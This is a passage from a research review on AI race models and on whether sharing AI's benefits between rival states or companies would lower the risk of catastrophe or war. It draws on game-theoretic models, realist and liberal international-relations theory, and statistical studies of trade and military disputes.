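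The two models also differ in how a race ends. In Tan's model, it ends when one state deploys AGI, and the other has no chance to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies see each other's progress and can react to it. Cooperation becomes harder if companies can hide their newest AI systems for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. The case for restraint is strongest if AI advances in visible steps, while Tan's argument for a nearly equal split applies best if a single step decides the race.

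### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much the contest itself speeds up an AI race. The model follows three companies from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power each may use to improve its AI, it takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6 percent.

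Gan's companies hurry because they want profits sooner, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize. A racing company will delay another month only if that cuts the cumulative danger by at least 8.3 percentage points. Its wish for early profits accounts for 0.25 points of this, the danger it ignores for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for 7.5. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25 points is enough.

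The contest's share of the extra risk depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger it adds, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest's average share is 65 percent. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest's share is 69 percent when it is removed first, 20 percent when it is removed second, and 44 percent on average. The two causes reinforce each other, so neither explains the whole race.

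One variation comes close to testing partial sharing. In the main version, half of the industry's eventual value goes to the winner of the contest, and the companies keep the rest whoever wins. If only a quarter goes to the winner, the companies cut the share of their computing power used to improve their AI from 50 to 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. If three quarters goes to the winner, the chance rises to 81 percent. Halving the prize still leaves far more danger than the common rule does.

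These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing companies use half their computing power to improve their AI. Gan then sets the contest's strength to produce that behaviour, so the method makes the contest look important. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, no contest is strong enough to produce that behaviour.

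Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development.

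The accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model, because each company gains as much as before by arriving first. The accord's audits might still lead companies to do more safety work, though Gan doesn't model how well they would work. But if each company raised the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, it would also raise the share it uses to improve its AI from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule accompanied the extra safety work.

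A company that slows down alone achieves little. If one company adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies keep some research private and release the rest late, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

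### Pledging the prize to others

Rivals might also slow down if the winner gave much of the prize away. Under a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies promise to give a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The loser then minds losing less, because much of the money goes to causes it values instead of to its rival.

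The effect depends on how much of the prize the companies pledge and how highly they value the causes it would fund. If two companies each pledge half the prize and value a donated dollar at 80 percent of a dollar they keep, enmity falls by 44 percent. With an initial enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. If the companies pledge the whole prize, they have nothing left to race for, and the leader can be completely safe. If they think that giving the money away is as bad as a disaster, the pledge has no effect.

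Companies may have good reason to sign. In the main example, two companies expect to do better by pledging the whole prize than by racing if they value a donated dollar at least 60 percent as much as one they keep. This threshold falls as the race becomes more dangerous. The formula gives a threshold of about 17 percent if losing is as bad as a disaster and the companies' capabilities tend to be closer together. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company can benefit from the extra safety without making the pledge itself.

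Of these models, this one comes closest to sharing AI benefits with the whole world. If Washington and Beijing both pledged much of their AI income to a fund for poorer countries, each would gain less by winning. But both would have to value the fund's work. Governments usually spend well under 1 percent of national income on foreign aid, so few seem to value money spent abroad at 60 percent of money spent at home. They might accept 17 percent if they thought the race was dangerous enough.

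Bova and colleagues also find that companies usually would not regret signing once they knew who was ahead, because they would still prefer the safer race. A leader so far ahead that it would have been safe anyway would regret it, because it would give up profits without gaining any safety. This result applies to companies that are still racing. A company that has already won no longer needs the extra safety and might become powerful enough to disrupt a lawsuit, so its promise needs some other guarantee.

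### What people do when they fall behind

Players in formal models calculate correctly, but real people often don't. So for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play online in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The game ended at random after at least five rounds, and whoever was ahead won a prize of 100 units. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. The chance was smaller for a winner who had sometimes chosen Safe.

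The researchers had predicted that players would take fewer risks in the 90 percent group than in the 60 percent group, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe just after their rival had. This resembles the middle range of the *W* example, in which each side copies the other.

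Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It was clearest when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were no more cautious when ahead than when behind.

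The experiment didn't test a shared prize, because the winner received all 100 units unless there was a tie. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments in which people often took greater risks when the winner received a larger share of the reward. These support the argument more directly, although their participants were not making decisions for governments. An AI race experiment that varied the loser's share would be a much better test.

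### From companies to states

Roussel and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues, and Tan model states. Gan, Bova and colleagues, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model companies. So do Fudenberg and Koh, who think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Armstrong and colleagues model "teams", which could be either. The basic reasoning applies to both states and companies, because it doesn't depend on who the players are.

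Gan's figures of 18 and 69 months don't apply to governments. They are for three companies competing for one commercial prize, and two governments could behave quite differently. Governments may be more cautious than companies, since they have to care about their citizens' lives as well as profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that players who counted the harm to society would find it easier to slow down. But a company's prize is mostly money, which is easy to divide, while a government may also want military power, and no court can hold it to a promise to share.

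A deal between Washington and Beijing to share the prize would also leave each country's companies competing with one another, so each government would still have to restrain its own laboratories. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single player and list this among their model's limitations. In Gan's model, three companies race without any foreign rival. Even with only two companies, the period lasts about 28 months and carries a 53 percent chance of catastrophe.

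## The case that sharing leaves rivalry untouched or feeds it

In the race models, a government's share of the gains is simply a benefit to it. Realists think a government must also consider what its rival will do with the rest. Realism, a school of international relations theory, starts from anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can protect them or enforce their agreements. Under anarchy, a deal that makes two rivals richer may still leave one of them less safe. Liberals, who expect trade and institutions to restrain states, accept that no such authority exists but dispute how much follows from its absence.

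### When the rival gains more

Joseph Grieco gave the realist worry a formula in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that a state's basic aim in any relationship is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities", because its security depends on its strength compared with theirs. If a deal brings a state *V* and its partner *W*, the state's utility is

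*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *k* measures how much the state cares about the gap. Grieco expected *k* to be small between allies and large between enemies, but never zero.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, applies the formula to a deal worth 25 units to one state and 60 to its partner. If *k* is 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it accepts. If *k* is 0.8, its utility is −3, so it rejects the deal and forgoes 25 units. It rejects the deal at any *k* above about 0.71.

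Lieshout uses the example against Grieco, who also wrote that a state will refuse whenever its partner gains more, although Grieco's own formula implies that it will sometimes accept. Lieshout's better objection is that Grieco leaves out what happens if there is no deal. A state that a third power is about to destroy will welcome an ally, however much more the ally gains. By the same reasoning, a laggard that expects to lose an AI race badly might accept a very unequal share. The leader has less reason to compromise because it is comfortable as things are.

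Benefit sharing usually requires the leader to accept that the laggard will gain more. Suppose the leader opens its AI services to the laggard and earns 5 in fees, while the laggard's firms gain 20. By Grieco's formula, the leader refuses if *k* is above one third. But if the laggard paid another 7.5 for access, both would gain 12.5. When both states have the same *k*, their utilities always add up to *V* + *W*, so they can split any deal with a positive total in a way that satisfies both. Relative gains then affect the terms of cooperation more than whether it is possible, at least where money can make up the difference, which may not be the case for military know-how.

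Duncan Snidal answered the realists by arguing that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, a result he defended in Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). In a group of ten states, for example, each might compare its own gain with the average gain of the other nine. If A takes a deal worth 25 to itself and 60 to B, the others gain an average of 6.7, so A gains more than they do on average. If A refuses and C takes its place, the others gain an average of 9.4 and A gets nothing, so a state that cares about its relative position should take the deal.

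Grieco replied that Snidal avoided the realist argument through his choice of assumptions. Snidal's argument is hard to apply to AI because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, so each mostly compares itself with the other. It applies better to sharing with third countries, except where a great power shares mainly to keep its rival out.

Robert Powell replied in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states worry about relative gains because of the constraints they face, such as how much they would lose by fighting, and not because of their preferences. Suppose B could use its extra strength from the 25–60 deal to seize 40 from A later. If B would lose only 10 by fighting, it will attack, and A should refuse the deal. If B would lose 50, it won't attack, and A should accept. A's preferences are the same in both cases. *'Absolute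 Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay by a political scientist, concludes from Powell's work that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause, because how much a government worries about relative gains depends on how dangerous its surroundings are.

By Powell's reasoning, nuclear powers should worry less than most states about relative gains, because attacking one another would be so destructive. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons to care about relative gains. One is that strength is useful even when nobody fights. In *Interstate Conflict and International Trade*, a review of economists' models, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025) point out that a country's share of a peaceful settlement grows with its arms relative to its opponent's. A government could therefore feel safe from invasion and still expect worse terms in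 every later negotiation if its rival grew relatively stronger.

According to the 2024 essay, when two states dispute territory, one can get more only if the other gets less, and any goodwill that follows is a separate benefit. This also complicates the case for benefit sharing. In 1993, China and India reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed after their war of 1962. India settled for less than it claimed, and better relations afterwards did not change that. An AI deal between Washington and Beijing might also bring large benefits, which would give both governments more to lose in a war over Taiwan, but they would still disagree about Taiwan.

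### Why a declining state might attack now

The commitment problem that Fearon described gives realists a stronger argument, because it doesn't assume that states care about rank. Suppose two states divide one unit of something valuable in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.3 in the second. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period.

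If the declining state attacks now, it expects 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.4. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole unit now, worth 1. Fighting in the second period would bring it an expected 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the rising state need not offer it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2, and the declining state attacks. The war destroys 0.4 in total, and both states would have preferred any deal that gave the declining state a total between 1.4 and 1.8.

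Nobody in this example is mistaken or greedy, and the rising state has already offered everything it can today. A higher cost of war would remove the motive:

| Cost of war to each side, per period | Attack now | Peace, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With the cost at 0.1, the declining state also has no reason to attack if its present chance of victory is 0.7 or lower. The same is true if its later chance falls only to 0.5, because peace is then worth 1.4, as much as attacking. The argument applies to a state that expects a steep fall and has a good chance to prevent it at fairly low cost.

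Guaranteeing the declining state a share of 0.4 in the second period would prevent war. The rising state would willingly promise this, since it would still keep 0.6, whereas a war now would leave it with an expected 0.2. But in the second period it can offer only 0.2, and the declining state will accept because fighting would bring no more. The declining state foresees this and attacks despite the promise. A promise to share AI income after winning the race has the same weakness. Whether any arrangement could make it credible is a separate problem.

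The timing of the benefit matters a great deal. Suppose peace also brings the declining state an income of 0.2 from AI ties, which war would end. If the income arrives in the first period, peace is worth 1.4 and the declining state has no motive to attack. If it arrives only in the second, it does not prevent the attack, because the rising state can leave its rival the income and keep the whole disputed unit. The later income would have to be 0.4 to keep the peace. A leader that wants to reassure a laggard should therefore start sharing before it has won.

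### Whether anyone would fight over an AI lead

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply this reasoning to superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. Nuclear powers are safe from one another today because each could retaliate after an attack. If superintelligence could disable that retaliation, a state without it would face about as steep a decline as a state can. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war: rivals may not understand what superintelligence would do, the state may hide its project, or rivals may believe they can still win. They point out that people who want to race already assume rivals understand the stakes, and that a project this large would be very hard to hide. The remaining possibility is a race close enough that rivals believe they can still win.

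Sharing technology with a laggard might remove its reason to attack, but it could also leave the two in a close race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can be careful without losing its lead only when it is well ahead, so sharing of this kind could lower the risk of war while raising the risk of an accident.

The cost of attacking a nuclear power looks far too high to fit the example, in which war stops being worthwhile once its cost reaches 0.3. Katzke and Futerman answer that the attacker might expect to keep the war limited. It could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, or perhaps tactical nuclear weapons, and hope that the victim would not respond with an all-out strike. The attack would have to come before the superintelligence was ready. They accept that if AI made armed forces stronger only gradually, other states could keep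 up and no lead would be decisive.

In the collection that Kreps and colleagues wrote for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and RAND, Fearon doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. He argues that it would give no state a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in one blow, or a perfect defence against them. The task is enormously complex, and nobody could test the plan in the real world. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. If he is right, a state that lags in AI keeps much of its bargaining power however far behind it falls, and has little reason to risk a war now.

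Miles Brundage shares Mueller's worry about what leaders believe, and warns that a government which thinks its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states can easily misjudge one another. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, whereas Brundage sees the speed itself as the danger. If Kreps is right, governments would reassure one another more by sharing information about their progress than by sharing income.

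Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack into three groups: protecting AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the rival, for example through transparency or technology-sharing agreements. Threats of retaliation work badly against cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance doesn't depend on identifying a culprit, so sharing can help, though it is unlikely to be enough alone.

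Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have gone to war, but that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so see nothing to prevent. They add that an attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, among others.

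They don't rule it out, however. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept the prospect of its rival gaining a decisive advantage. A government might take a similar risk if it saw its rival's AI systems improving themselves rapidly. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side may think it would win. And since Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, an AI race could turn a crisis there into a war.

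The doubters have the stronger argument for now. An attacker would have to believe that its rival's lead was about to become decisive, that an attack would stop it, and that the war would stay limited. But leaders' disbelief that an AI lead could be decisive protects them less each year, now that President Trump speaks of AI as a race that settles everything. Benefit sharing could weaken the first belief by making a rival's lead look less decisive. It can do little about the other two, which depend on how well states protect their data centres and how credibly they threaten to respond.

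### Access that a rival can switch off

Commercial peace theory holds that dependence on trade restrains both partners. Realists see the same dependence as a vulnerability, since a state that cannot do without a supply may fight to secure it. The political scientist Dale Copeland combined the two views in his trade expectations theory. A state benefits from reorganising its economy around trade while the trade lasts, but if it then loses the trade, it ends up worse off than if it had never started. Its dependence is therefore the benefit of trading plus the cost of losing access. Whether this leads to peace or war depends on how long the state expects the trade to continue.

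Suppose trade leaves a state 30 units better off than if it had always been self-sufficient, and a cut-off would leave it 40 units worse off than that same baseline, because it has let its own industries close. If it thinks the trade has a 90 percent chance of lasting, it expects 0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 40 = 23. At 30 percent, it expects −19. If it values a war to seize the supplies at −10, it prefers peace only while it thinks the trade has more than a 43 percent chance of lasting. A less dependent state, which would gain 10 from trade and lose 10 from a cut-off, expects 8 and −4 at the same two probabilities, and prefers peace at both. Heavy dependence therefore makes peace more attractive to a state that expects trade to last, but makes war more likely if that expectation falls. Copeland used this argument to explain why Germany and Japan turned to war in the late 1930s, when they depended on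 trade less than they had in the 1920s.

Countries could become dependent on AI quite easily. If a country's hospitals, banks and tax offices ran on a rival's models, its staff would gradually lose the ability to work without them, and a cut-off would do more damage each year. By Copeland's reasoning, a generous sharing programme that the next administration in Washington or the next party congress in Beijing might cancel could be more dangerous than a smaller one that everyone expected to last.

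In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named governments' use of such ties "weaponized interdependence." They observed that global finance and communications run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). In 2012, under European and American pressure, SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions, disconnected Iranian banks. AI also depends on hubs, including a handful of chip designers, chipmakers and cloud companies. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and in 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

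The liberal reply is that such weapons restrain both sides when each holds one. If Washington can withhold chips and Beijing can withhold minerals, each has a reason to leave the other alone. This is closer to deterrence than to the trust that advocates of sharing hope for. It may not last, because each government also has a reason to find other suppliers. Sharing models that the recipient runs on its own computers would remove the vulnerability to a cutoff, but it would also remove the income that a war would put at risk.

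Sharing with third countries can also weaken the ties between rivals. Garfinkel and Syropoulos report a 2008 model by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig in which trade between two rivals makes a peaceful settlement more likely, while trade with other countries makes it less likely, because the rivals then need each other less. If the United States and China each gained many foreign customers for its AI, those customers might prosper while the two powers lost one of their reasons to avoid conflict.

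### Prosperity buys arms

The last and simplest realist argument is that richer states can afford more weapons. World military spending is a little over 2 percent of world income. A country that spends 2 percent of a $20 trillion economy on its armed forces spends $400 billion a year. If AI doubled its economy, the same 2 percent would be $800 billion, without anyone deciding to rearm. The country could then afford more ships, satellites and foreign bases, and might take sides in distant disputes it had previously left alone.

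The balance of power would stay the same if every country grew at the same rate, but in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's review, the smaller of two trading partners gains more in proportion to its size. For example, a large country might have an income of 100 and spend 3 on arms, while a small one has an income of 50 and spends 2, or 40 percent of their combined arms spending. If trade then brings the large country 4 and the small one 10, and each spends a tenth of its gain on arms, the small country's share rises to 47 percent. The shift can be larger in the models, because the smaller country also spends a larger share of its gain on arms. The larger country is still richer and stronger, but its loss of relative power can outweigh its gains from trade.

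Trade can also raise the value of what two countries are disputing. If it makes disputed land more valuable, both arm more heavily, and the extra military spending may exceed their gains from trade. If it makes the land less valuable, they arm less. Widespread use of AI would probably increase demand for advanced chips, and with it the value of controlling Taiwan's factories.

Another of the pair's papers, *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (2025), shows why equality might not make war less likely. Two countries must arm in every period to defend their claims to a disputed resource. A war would destroy some of the resource and end their trade, but the winner would no longer need to arm against its rival. Evenly matched countries arm the most, so they would save the most by fighting once. When the two countries' goods are too similar for trade to bring large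 gains, armed peace is stable only if one country is much bigger than the other. Goldstein and Salib expect a balance between the United States and China to make war less likely, but in this model raising the weaker country to parity can make war more likely.

The two papers also contain the best liberal reply. When rivals sell different goods to each other, a country that arms to take more of the disputed land leaves its rival with less land to produce the goods the first country buys, which raises their price. Each side therefore arms less than it would without trade. Countries that compete for the same export market have the opposite incentive, because weakening the rival raises the price of what they both sell. In data that Garfinkel and Syropoulos cite from their work with Yoto Yotov, countries spend more on their armed forces when trade with rivals is more costly, and less when trade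 with friends is more costly. This finding fits the theory and suggests that selling AI to a rival would do more to limit arming than competing with that rival to sell AI elsewhere, though it concerns trade in general, not AI.

Governments that arm only to be safe can still make one another less secure. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), Fearon models states that are unsure whether others want their territory. Each arms to deter an attack, but paying for weapons makes peace worth less to it. It then has more to gain by overturning that peace, which gives its neighbours more reason to arm. Income from AI could slow this spiral by making peace more valuable, provided governments didn't spend most of it on weapons.

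In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model, peace between two countries is stable if war would be destructive enough, however little they trade and however they divide the disputed resource. The gains from trade then determine only whether they arm. An all-out war between the United States and China would surely be that destructive, so sharing AI's benefits might change their military budgets more than their chances of fighting one. The limited strikes on data centres that Katzke and Futerman fear could fall below that level of destruction.

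## Statistical evidence on trade and military disputes

Liberals and realists can each build a consistent model of how trade affects rivals, so choosing between them requires historical evidence. Since about 1980, political scientists and economists have compared thousands of pairs of states, and most find that pairs that trade more have fewer military disputes. They still disagree about how to measure trade dependence and whether trade causes peace or follows from it, and some find that trade with third countries makes disputes more likely.

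### How the studies work

Each observation is a dyad-year, meaning one pair of states in one year. Researchers code it 1 if the two states had a militarized dispute that year and 0 if they did not, then estimate how the chance of a dispute changes with the amount they trade. Almost all observations are 0. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, counted 536,381 dyad-years from 1950 to 2000, of which only 2,390, or about one in 224, included a display of force, a use of force or a war.

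For any pair of states, trade can be measured as a share of either one's national income. John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who did much of the statistical work on trade and military disputes, use the lower share, because the state that would lose less by fighting is freer to use force. In 2024 the United States and China traded about $580 billion in goods, roughly 2 percent of American national income and 3 percent of China's, so by this measure their dependence would be about 2 percent.

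Pairs of states also differ in ways that affect both trade and conflict. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and also fight more, so a comparison that ignored distance would make trade appear to increase conflict. Allies may trade more and fight less because they share an enemy, which would exaggerate how much trade reduces conflict. When researchers estimate the effect of trade, they therefore usually control for distance, a shared border, an alliance, the balance of military power, and how democratic the less democratic state is.

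### Fewer disputes between trading partners

Oneal, Oneal and colleagues (1996), in *The Liberal Peace*, added trade dependence to an existing test of whether democracies avoid fighting one another, using data for 1950 to 1985. Oneal and Russett (1997), in *The Classical Liberals Were Right*, concluded from the same period that scholars had underrated trade's contribution to peace. For those years, Russett, Oneal and Davis, in *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace*, found that a pair of states was 38 percent less likely to have a dispute than a baseline pair if its trade was larger relative to income and growing faster, each by one standard deviation.

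In *The Kantian Peace*, Oneal and Russett (1999) extended the test to 1885–1992 and found that trade still went with fewer disputes. This suggests that such results do not simply reflect the Cold War, which divided the world into two blocs that traded little with each other. In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) put the reduction at 43 percent when both states depend on their trade with each other. Higher levels of democracy went with a reduction of 33 percent, and shared membership of many international organisations with 24 percent. They also cite an independent check by Scott Bennett and Allan Stam, who found that interdependence went with peace in nine of twelve tests.

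A 43 percent reduction matters most for pairs of countries already at high risk. In Martin and colleagues' data, countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart had about a 5 percent chance of a dispute each year. A 43 percent cut would lower that to 2.9 percent. Over ten years, if each year were independent, the chance of at least one dispute would fall from 40 to 25 percent, so many neighbours that traded heavily would still have one.

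### Why Barbieri found the opposite

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied the earlier period from 1870 to 1938 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Her data covered 14,341 dyad-years, with 270 disputes and 14 wars. Low to moderate interdependence reduced the chance of a dispute, but extensive interdependence increased it. Trade ties had no effect on whether states went to war.

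Barbieri did not divide trade by national income, partly because the data for those years were poor. She divided a state's trade with its partner by the state's total trade. Gartzke and Li (2003), in *Measure for Measure*, found that this choice was enough to produce the disagreement. Two imaginary countries show how far apart the measures can be:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
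| Total foreign trade | $20 billion | $400 billion |
| Trade with its rival | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Rival's share of total trade (Barbieri) | 50% | 10% |
| Trade with rival as share of income (Oneal and Russett) | 1% | 4% |

Barbieri measures a country's dependence on a rival as the rival's share of the country's total trade. Oneal and Russett measure it as trade with the rival divided by the country's income, which equals Barbieri's measure multiplied by the country's openness (its total trade divided by its income). If country A does 50 percent of its trade with its rival and has an openness of 2 percent, its trade with the rival equals 1 percent of its income. If country B does 10 percent of its trade with its rival and has an openness of 40 percent, the figure is 4 percent. Country A is therefore five times as dependent as country B by Barbieri's measure, but only a quarter as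 dependent by Oneal and Russett's.

Gartzke and Li tested both measures on the same kind of data and found that a larger trade share went with more disputes, while a larger ratio of trade to income went with fewer. They also found that states with a high trade share tend to be less open to trade, and that less open states have more disputes. A high trade share, which is Barbieri's measure, may therefore partly reflect how little a country trades overall.

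Oneal and Russett's measure fits the benefit-sharing argument better, because a government can only fear losing what its economy uses. A country might buy all its AI services from one foreign supplier and still use very little AI. It would look completely dependent if measured by share of purchases, but a cut-off would hardly hurt it.

Oneal and Russett's result may still depend on which other influences they included. The economist Cullen Goenner tested the two sides' specifications against each other, and each failed. In *Uncertainty of the Liberal Peace*, he considered all 65,536 possible combinations of the 16 variables that the two sides had used. He discarded those that fitted the data badly and averaged the rest, giving more weight to those that fitted better. Trade no longer had a significant effect on disputes, although democracy did.

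### Which pairs of states

Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, reran their critics' tests on data for 1950 to 1992. They found no relationship between trade and peace across all dyads (pairs of states), but they did find one among "politically relevant" dyads, which include a major power or share a border and account for most disputes. Pairs like Paraguay and Mongolia would stay at peace whether or not they traded, so including thousands of them can hide an effect on states that might fight. The relationship became stronger when Russett and Oneal used their preferred measures of trade and distance. They also found no evidence that one-sided dependence increases conflict, which is encouraging for benefit sharing, since the receiver is usually more dependent than the giver.

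Trade seems to reduce disputes within pairs of states that include at least one major power. This group includes the pairs formed by the United States, China and Russia, but also pairs like the United States and Paraguay. If the five permanent members of the UN Security Council count as the major powers, today's 193 member states form 950 such pairs, and only 10 of them consist of two major powers. An average over the whole group is very weak evidence about those 10.

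Martin and colleagues added a separate control for permanent members of the UN Security Council. Pairs that included one had about 37 percent higher odds of a dispute, and the results for trade barely changed. This control allows for great powers having more disputes than other states, but it still assumes that trade restrains them equally well.

The 1885–1992 study also leaves out 1915–1920 and 1940–1946, according to *Democracy -> International Peace?*, a summary on a University of British Columbia blog. Its data therefore include the outbreaks of war in 1914 and 1939, but not the 1941 attacks by Germany on the Soviet Union and by Japan on the United States.

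Pairs of states are also less independent than the standard calculations assume. If three allies fight four opponents, the data record one war as twelve pairs at war. *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* accounts for geographical proximity and for such links between disputes. Trade, democracy and international organisations then lose most of their statistical power, though democracy still goes with a lower chance of a dispute. This is among the most damaging criticisms of the evidence on trade, because treating linked observations as separate evidence exaggerates how certain the result is.

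### Whether trade brings peace or peace brings trade

Trade and peace could also go together because peace encourages trade. Merchants avoid countries that may soon be at war, and governments restrict sales to their enemies. Martin and colleagues estimate that a dispute cuts trade between the two states to more than 35 percent below what their size and distance would predict, and that trade takes about 17 years to recover. In some of their estimates, trade is already below its expected level three years before the dispute. If traders expect a dispute and withdraw, low trade will predict conflict even if it does not cause it.

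In 2001, Oneal and Russett tested whether two countries' past trade helps predict disputes between them after accounting for their past disputes. They found that it does, especially for disputes in which soldiers die. Their earlier work suggested that a dispute reduces trade by only 8 percent, a weaker effect than that of trade on disputes. The size of the effect of disputes on trade remains unsettled, with estimates of 8 and 35 percent.

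In 1998 Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker proposed controlling for how long a pair of countries has been at peace, and found that trade then had no significant effect on military disputes. Oneal and Russett object that trade may itself cause long periods of peace, so this control removes part of trade's effect. They add that the effect remains under this control in data covering longer periods.

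In 2004, Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated equations for trade and conflict together and found that conflict reduces trade but trade doesn't reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) that the conflict equation had left out the distance between the two states, which affects both trade and fighting. When they added distance, trade was again associated with fewer disputes. They also argue that leaders would be irrational to ignore the trade they would lose in a conflict. Gartzke and colleagues' bargaining example weakens that argument, because a rival who knows what a government stands to lose can demand more from it.

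Earlier in 2010, Keshk and colleagues tried 36 versions of their own model. Trade significantly increased conflict in eight versions, significantly reduced it in eight others, and had no clear effect in most of the rest.

Goenner (2011), in *Simultaneity between Trade and Conflict*, looked for the reason. Separating the effect of trade on conflict from the reverse effect requires an instrument, something that changes how much two states trade but has no effect of its own on whether they fight. Goenner's tests showed that the instruments in the 2004 model did not meet this condition, and neither did those in a 2005 study by Hyung Min Kim and David Rousseau, who had found that trade increases conflict. Kim and Rousseau's data also contained mistakes. For example, the count of unbroken years of peace between the United States and Canada stayed at zero from 1920 to 1992. With the correct values,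 the link between trade and greater conflict was no longer significant.

Goenner's own instruments were the difference in land per person between the two countries, which affects what they can usefully sell each other, and the amount they had traded earlier. With these, trade significantly reduced conflict, and conflict reduced trade. The second instrument is open to doubt because merchants who foresee conflict may already have cut their trade. Trade's effect on conflict also stopped being significant when Goenner removed distance from the model. On balance, the evidence suggests that trade and peace encourage each other, but the size of trade's effect remains uncertain because adding or removing one variable can make it statistically insignificant.

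### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

World trade grew enormously in the late twentieth century without an obvious fall in the number of military disputes, and Martin and colleagues set out to explain why. In their model, as in Fearon's account, private information can stop two states from settling, and a higher joint cost of war makes a settlement more likely.

They estimate the loss from war, as a share of welfare, with the formula

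loss = *σλ*/(*σ* − 1) + *τ*<sub>b</sub>*b* − (*λ*/(*σ* − 1) − *τ*<sub>m</sub>)*m*

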